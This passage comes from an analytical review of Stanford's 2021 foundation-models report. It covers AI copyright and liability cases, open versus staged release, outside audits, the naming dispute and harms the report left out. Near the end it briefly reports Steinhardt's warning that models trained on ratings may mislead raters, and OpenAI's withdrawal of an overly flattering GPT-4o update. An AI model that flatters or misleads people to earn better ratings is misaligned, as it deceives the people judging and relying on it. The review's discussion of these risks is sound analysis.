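To identify AI's effect, researchers would need to know what these workers' employment would have been without it. The occupations most exposed to AI differ from others in other ways too. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic, and many of their jobs are remote and so can move abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap after excluding technology firms and jobs that can be done remotely, which weakens those explanations. However, Fairlie and Wu found some link between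 graduates' unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work. The evidence fits reduced hiring of young people in some occupations better than mass unemployment, but how much AI contributed is uncertain.

The report gives two reasons not to read too much into small early effects: general-purpose technologies can take decades to change an economy, and official statistics miss some of the benefits. Both are reasonable, but they also mean that a few years of weak results could hardly disprove the prediction of large productivity gains.

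### Copyright in training data

The main legal dispute over training data concerns fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market. According to the report, the outcome might depend largely on whether courts saw training as transformative, meaning that it adds something new and does not substitute for the original.

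In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use, and both found the training transformative. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence that the training hurt their sales. He also wrote that such training would often be illegal, since models can be used to flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce more competitors.

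The ruling on piracy still exposed Anthropic to enormous damages, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The sum is better understood as payment for pirating books than as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, as Mills calls it, because Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was lawful.

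The first appeals court ruling went against the company that had trained the AI. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it and based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for the Third Circuit that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw and had used its material for a very similar purpose.

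The court pointed out that ROSS's system only returned existing passages and did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that companies like OpenAI have reason for concern. On the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Merger matters for headnotes because they often closely follow the language of the opinions they summarize.

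US courts have therefore not fully settled whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. Two trial judges have accepted training generative models on books, one of them reluctantly, but their rulings do not bind other courts. The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in only a few states. A company that pirates its data or uses it to build a direct substitute for the original is in the weakest legal position.

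The report also discussed whether collecting data from websites could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that collecting publicly accessible data probably does not violate the Act. Website owners have other legal arguments. For example, Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 accuse it of circumventing technical protections, as Mills reports.

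### Liability and authorship

The report discussed how courts would divide liability among users, application builders and foundation model providers. The leading case on harm from a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company that makes Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, arguing among other things that it had supplied a component of the product.

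In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for the design-defect claims and let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. That theory could matter to every foundation model developer, because it could be used to sue the company that supplied a model as well as the one that built the application. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

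The report also predicted claims under civil rights law over biased decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against the company that supplied employers' screening software, not only against the employers.

Legal protection for a model's output raises questions about free speech and ownership. In the Garcia case, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In a preliminary decision, Judge Conway was not prepared to accept that the output was speech. Higher courts have yet to settle the issue.

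The law on authorship is clearer. The report observed that US copyright law did not recognize computer programs as authors. The courts confirmed this after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

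Thaler's case did not establish how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI to hold copyright in it. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, but users can claim protection for their own changes to the output or for how they select and arrange it. The office had already refused to register an image by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts to make it. Allen challenged that decision in court in 2024.

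## Arguments over power, release and who wrote the report

The section on the ethics of scale discusses who should build foundation models, who should get to use them and who should check them. Measurements cannot settle these questions, but events since 2021 have tested several assumptions behind its answers.

### Concentration of power

Bommasani and colleagues expected foundation models to favor organizations that already had money and data. They cited an estimate that training GPT-3 cost over $4.6 million and that research and development cost $11.4 million to $27.6 million. If bigger models kept working better, only governments, large technology companies and well-funded start-ups could compete. The market might then resemble weapons or chip manufacturing, where a few firms dominate.

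Data could make developers' position more secure. A developer that licenses its model to a hospital might require the hospital to send back the data it collects, much as lenders that use credit scores send information to the companies that calculate them. The authors also feared a race to gather the largest dataset by questionable means. They cited Clearview AI, which took people's photos from social media without consent and sold face recognition software to police departments.

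Training costs did rise. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In the economics section, the authors also predicted a lasting gap between private models and those open to the public. That prediction has proved less accurate, since Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights (the trained parameters) of models that compete with many commercial ones. But these companies are large or well funded, unlike grassroots groups such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, which the authors had called encouraging alternatives.

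People who download a model also need computers that can run it, so *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it. Access also depends on resources, technical usability and whether the model suits their purpose. A small clinic that can't run an open model may get more from renting a closed one. The 2021 report made a similar point about computing power, though its authors hoped that smaller and more efficient models would lower the barrier.

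### The argument for release

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to allow time for testing and for society to prepare. It published the full version, about twelve times larger, eight months later. By then, testers had found some of the model's abilities and faults, but far from all of them.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the benefits of release outweigh the harms. A government able to run a large disinformation or hacking campaign could probably build a similar model itself, so withholding a model would not stop it. People who could not build a model might use a released one for spam, fake reviews or cheating on tests. But outside researchers would find faults and uses that the developers had missed, and could adapt models to languages that companies neglect.

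This was plausible for GPT-2, but it assumes that people who cannot build a model also cannot do much damage with one. It also treats different kinds of access alike, referring to attackers who can use "a released model or API". An application programming interface (API) lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off a user. AI as Normal Technology's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

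Girish Sastry argued for finer distinctions in a 2021 commentary on the report, suggesting there might be "a vast and underexplored design space of release options". Liang, Bommasani and colleagues took up the idea in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), asking what a developer releases, to whom, when and how. For example, a developer could let researchers study the weights on its own computers, which allows deeper work than an API without giving up control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that a growing number of large labs were releasing some models openly and keeping others closed.

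Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technology such as search engines. If a criminal uses an open model to write fraudulent emails, the marginal risk is the additional fraud, after allowing for what the criminal could have written anyway and what spam filters would have caught. This increase may be small even when the model is capable of harm.

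Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others applied this test in 2024 and found the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse. They expected the answer to change as models and defenses improved. Their work supports the 2021 conclusion for the models of its time, but it is not an independent check, because Bommasani and Liang helped write both. Weak evidence of added risk also does not show that the added risk is small.

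In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so capable at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Someone who could never train such a model might use it to do far more harm than sending spam. The 2021 argument for release therefore does not apply to a model like this, at least not to releasing its weights.

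In June, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to general use, with safeguards that routed some requests to a weaker model. It could route requests this way because it had not released the weights. Restricting access to Mythos Preview first fits the 2021 report's support for staged release better than its general conclusion in favor of release.

### Early access and outside audits

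Bommasani and colleagues wanted a neutral board, or federal auditors, to decide who gets early access during a staged release. If the developer chooses the testers, people may accuse it of favoritism, and testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access.

The board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 was less independent. A researcher would submit a proposal of two or three pages, and at least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess it. The board would make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision and could overrule the board only in public. This might have made companies more willing to take part, but it left them with the power that the neutral board was supposed to remove. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observed that no organization existed to set a common standard for responsible release.

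Anthropic itself chose which organizations received Mythos Preview, through a program called Project Glasswing. It gave them the model to secure their own software, not to audit the model. Companies that maintain widely used software were an obvious choice, and leaving the decision to a board might have delayed urgent repairs. Favoritism is still a problem, because early access to such a model gives companies a commercial advantage as well as better security, and the organizations left out had no neutral body to appeal to.

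The 2021 report called for giving many outside researchers access to the training data and to a model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to small changes inside it, so that they could audit the model. Companies have not moved far in this direction. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The index measures what companies publish, not whether it is accurate, so a high score cannot replace an audit.

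Outside audits gained political support in 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December as part of a voluntary accord with the White House. Illinois went further and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

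These measures accept that developers should not be the only judges of their own models, but they differ from the 2021 proposal in who judges the models and when. An auditor that a company hires has a reason to keep its client happy, which is similar to the problem the neutral board was meant to solve. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release, whereas the 2021 proposal was for outsiders to test a model before everyone could use it.

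### The dispute over the name

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the new name "an attempt at erasure". She told Tech Brew, in *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, that someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the history of criticism of large language models, or learn that Google had fired Timnit Gebru over such criticism.

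That history centers on a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. The title refers to the idea that a model strings words together by probability, without regard to meaning. The paper urged researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs first, document their data instead of taking everything on the web, and pursue research other than building ever larger models.

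Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after refusing to remove her name from the paper, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, and Mitchell lost hers about two months later. Both say Google forced them out. Google said Gebru had resigned and that it had fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct, TIME reported.

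In their October 2021 reply to critics, Bommasani and Liang conceded that the new term "foundation model" might obscure earlier criticism. They defended it because "large language model" leaves out models of images, proteins and much else. They also thought it made the criticism more serious, since a fault in a foundation affects whatever people build on it.

The Society chapter cites the Stochastic Parrots paper on documentation, carbon emissions and the unequal effects of climate change, among other subjects, but does not mention the dismissals. This omission is notable because the chapter raises the concern that auditors could lose access for reporting unflattering results, and the Google case was a prominent example of critics losing their jobs.

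Whittaker's prediction about public memory has mostly not come true. "Large language model" is still in common use, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. But "foundation model" did enter government language, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so an official who starts from that term could still miss the older literature.

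The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik raised a different objection in *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021). He thought the name suggested that these models were the basis for all of AI research, and he called them "castles in the air" because they lacked experience of the physical world. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis also doubted the models' abilities. Later progress has largely overtaken these doubts, but Malik's advice on research policy does not depend on them. He thought it sensible for Google or Microsoft to invest heavily in language models, but wanted universities to explore neglected ideas. Bommasani and Liang answered that studying foundation models need not displace other work, though they did not explain how universities with limited money and staff would avoid the trade-off.

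### Whether to build at all

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, objected that the Stanford workshop on the report took widespread use of the models for granted. She asked on Twitter, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" She also asked whether industry would listen if universities and governments gave that answer.

Bommasani and colleagues say that developers can refuse to build an application. They suggest reconsidering one when the affected community protests, or when public policy or more funding would deal with the problem better. They also answer the excuse that somebody else will build a worse version. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, they argue that it matters whether a person does wrong or merely fails to prevent someone else from doing it, so comparing outcomes is not enough.

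An engineer may have reason to resign from a project, but resigning will not stop it. The report acknowledges this, noting that once one company builds an ethically dubious model, its competitors suffer if they don't follow. It therefore argues that the profession should develop shared codes, and compares AI with medicine, which has oaths, ethics boards and a drug regulator. It also calls for people to be able to refuse the use of their data, and to withdraw consent they gave before anyone had thought of the present use.

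The report therefore included Bender's "don't" as a possible answer, and Bommasani and Liang repeated in October that the current trajectory was "not inevitable". Her complaint still has some force, because the discussion of refusal fills about a page and a half at the end of the chapter and doesn't name any foundation model that a developer should have declined to build. Most of the other recommendations are about building and releasing models more carefully.

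The answer to the second half of her question has been discouraging. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading labs did not agree to a pause, as one would expect from the report's argument about competition. But the letter had no legal force, so their response is weak evidence of what they would do if a government told them to stop.

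### Authors and funding

Mitchell spoke at the workshop in August 2021. Stanford CRFM's program lists her talk as "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". She criticized the lack of diversity among the founding faculty of HAI, CRFM's parent institute, and questioned the consequences of depending on technology companies for computing power. Bommasani and Liang agreed that diversity of people, institutions and disciplines was necessary but said it was not sufficient.

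The report had more than a hundred authors from many departments, but they were all part of one wealthy university's project. Its fairness section warns that teams may overlook harms to people who are not represented in them. By that reasoning, having many Stanford authors is only a partial remedy.

Whittaker developed the argument about money in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. Modern AI needs data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who want to work on it need those companies' help and have a reason not to offend them. She compared this to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. In Tech Brew, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI made a blunter comparison to doctors who endorsed cigarettes in the 1950s.

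There is good evidence of close ties to industry. The 2022 version of the report discloses that Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation were funding CRFM in July of that year, but adds that the money was not directly connected to the report. That does not establish who was funding the center while the first version was being written. VentureBeat's *Foundation models risk exacerbating ML's ethical challenges* noted that one co-author, a co-director of HAI, had held a senior position at Google Cloud AI. The acknowledgments thank Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who had publicly defended the company's handling of the Stochastic Parrots paper. They also thank Biderman and Emma Strubell, whose research had drawn attention to the energy cost of training language models.

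None of this shows that a company changed the text, and several passages would have been unwelcome to a funder. The authors warn about the power of dominant technology companies, ask that outsiders be allowed to see training data, and say that companies can exaggerate progress in interpretability to "ethics-wash" their models. The kind of influence Whittaker described would be hard to detect from the text, because it affects which projects researchers choose and which subjects they leave alone. Drafts or correspondence could show that a company intervened directly, but they probably wouldn't show this kind of influence.

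The Stanford researchers also had an interest in what they recommended. Their report calls for universities to audit foundation models and build some themselves, which would require a great deal of money. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told *Wired* that he respected the researchers, but that inventing a name and founding a center looked like planting a flag, which could help with fundraising. The recommendation may still be right. Universities that could build large models would depend less on companies for access, although they would depend more on whoever paid for the computers.

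### Harms the chapter left out

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, the 2024 paper that objected to adding up benefits and harms, sorts harms into 14 categories, ranging from toxic output and privacy violations to the exploitation of labor and natural resources. The chapter's six sections each cover several harms, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Much of the paper's content overlaps with the chapter's, including discrimination, disinformation, copyright, carbon emissions and concentrated power.

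The clearest omission is labor. The Society chapter mentions the people who label data only as a possible source of bias, and does not discuss their pay or conditions. In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer. ChatGPT came out after the report, but Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri had described the hidden workforce behind AI in their book *Ghost Work* two years before it.

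The environment section covers pollution from chip factories but not the water that data centers use for cooling. Google reported that a median Gemini text prompt in 2025 used 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops, not counting the water used to generate the electricity. The harm depends on how many prompts a data center handles and how scarce water is nearby.

The legality section focuses on US law, which has become a larger limitation over time. The European Commission proposed its AI Act four months before the report appeared, and the final 2024 law places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

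The chapter also says almost nothing about armed forces, beyond a passing reference to cyberwarfare. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. The chapter doesn't consider people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which was central to the Garcia lawsuit. The psychological harm it discusses comes from abuse and stereotypes. A test for toxic language would miss emotional dependence, because a lonely teenager can come to depend on a chatbot that is always kind.

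These omissions are consistent with the criticism that the authors were too alike, but they do not prove it. Most of the authors studied models for a living, and people tend to write about what they study. Some uses, such as long emotional conversations, were also much less common in 2021.

Another criticism is that work on bias distracts from the questions of who controls AI systems and whether they should exist, as Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A hiring model could treat every group equally and still let one company set the standard for hundreds of employers. This argument applies less easily to the Society chapter, which devotes several pages to power and cites Pratyusha Kalluri, a co-author of the report who had urged researchers to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is fair. Research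 on bias also has practical value, because a rejected applicant may need proof of discrimination to win in court.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that the report paid too little attention to future dangers. He accepted its two main themes, emergence and homogenization, but thought it had not followed them to their conclusions. New abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. GPT-3's skill at arithmetic, for instance, emerged over a 30-fold increase in size. Hacking ability might appear the same way, too quickly for defenders to prepare. He also expected deception, because developers increasingly train models on people's ratings, and a model can sometimes get a better rating by misleading the rater. The Mapping paper makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AI policy neglects present harms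 in favor of speculative ones.

Homogenization would then slow the response, since a model that many systems rely on is hard to replace. Steinhardt estimated that a new ability takes six months to five years to become widespread, while institutions often take years or decades to react. The report covers AI safety and alignment in a technical section, so the Society chapter does not consider how governments or companies would cope with such a change.

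The restriction of Mythos Preview supports Steinhardt's warning about hacking. His warning about ratings also has some support. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery is a mild form of the problem, and it does not show that the model was planning to deceive anyone. The record on the speed of institutions is mixed. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before offering a similar model to the public, so a company that controls a model can act in advance. Legislatures have been slower. The first audits that Illinois requires will come more than six years after Steinhardt wrote.
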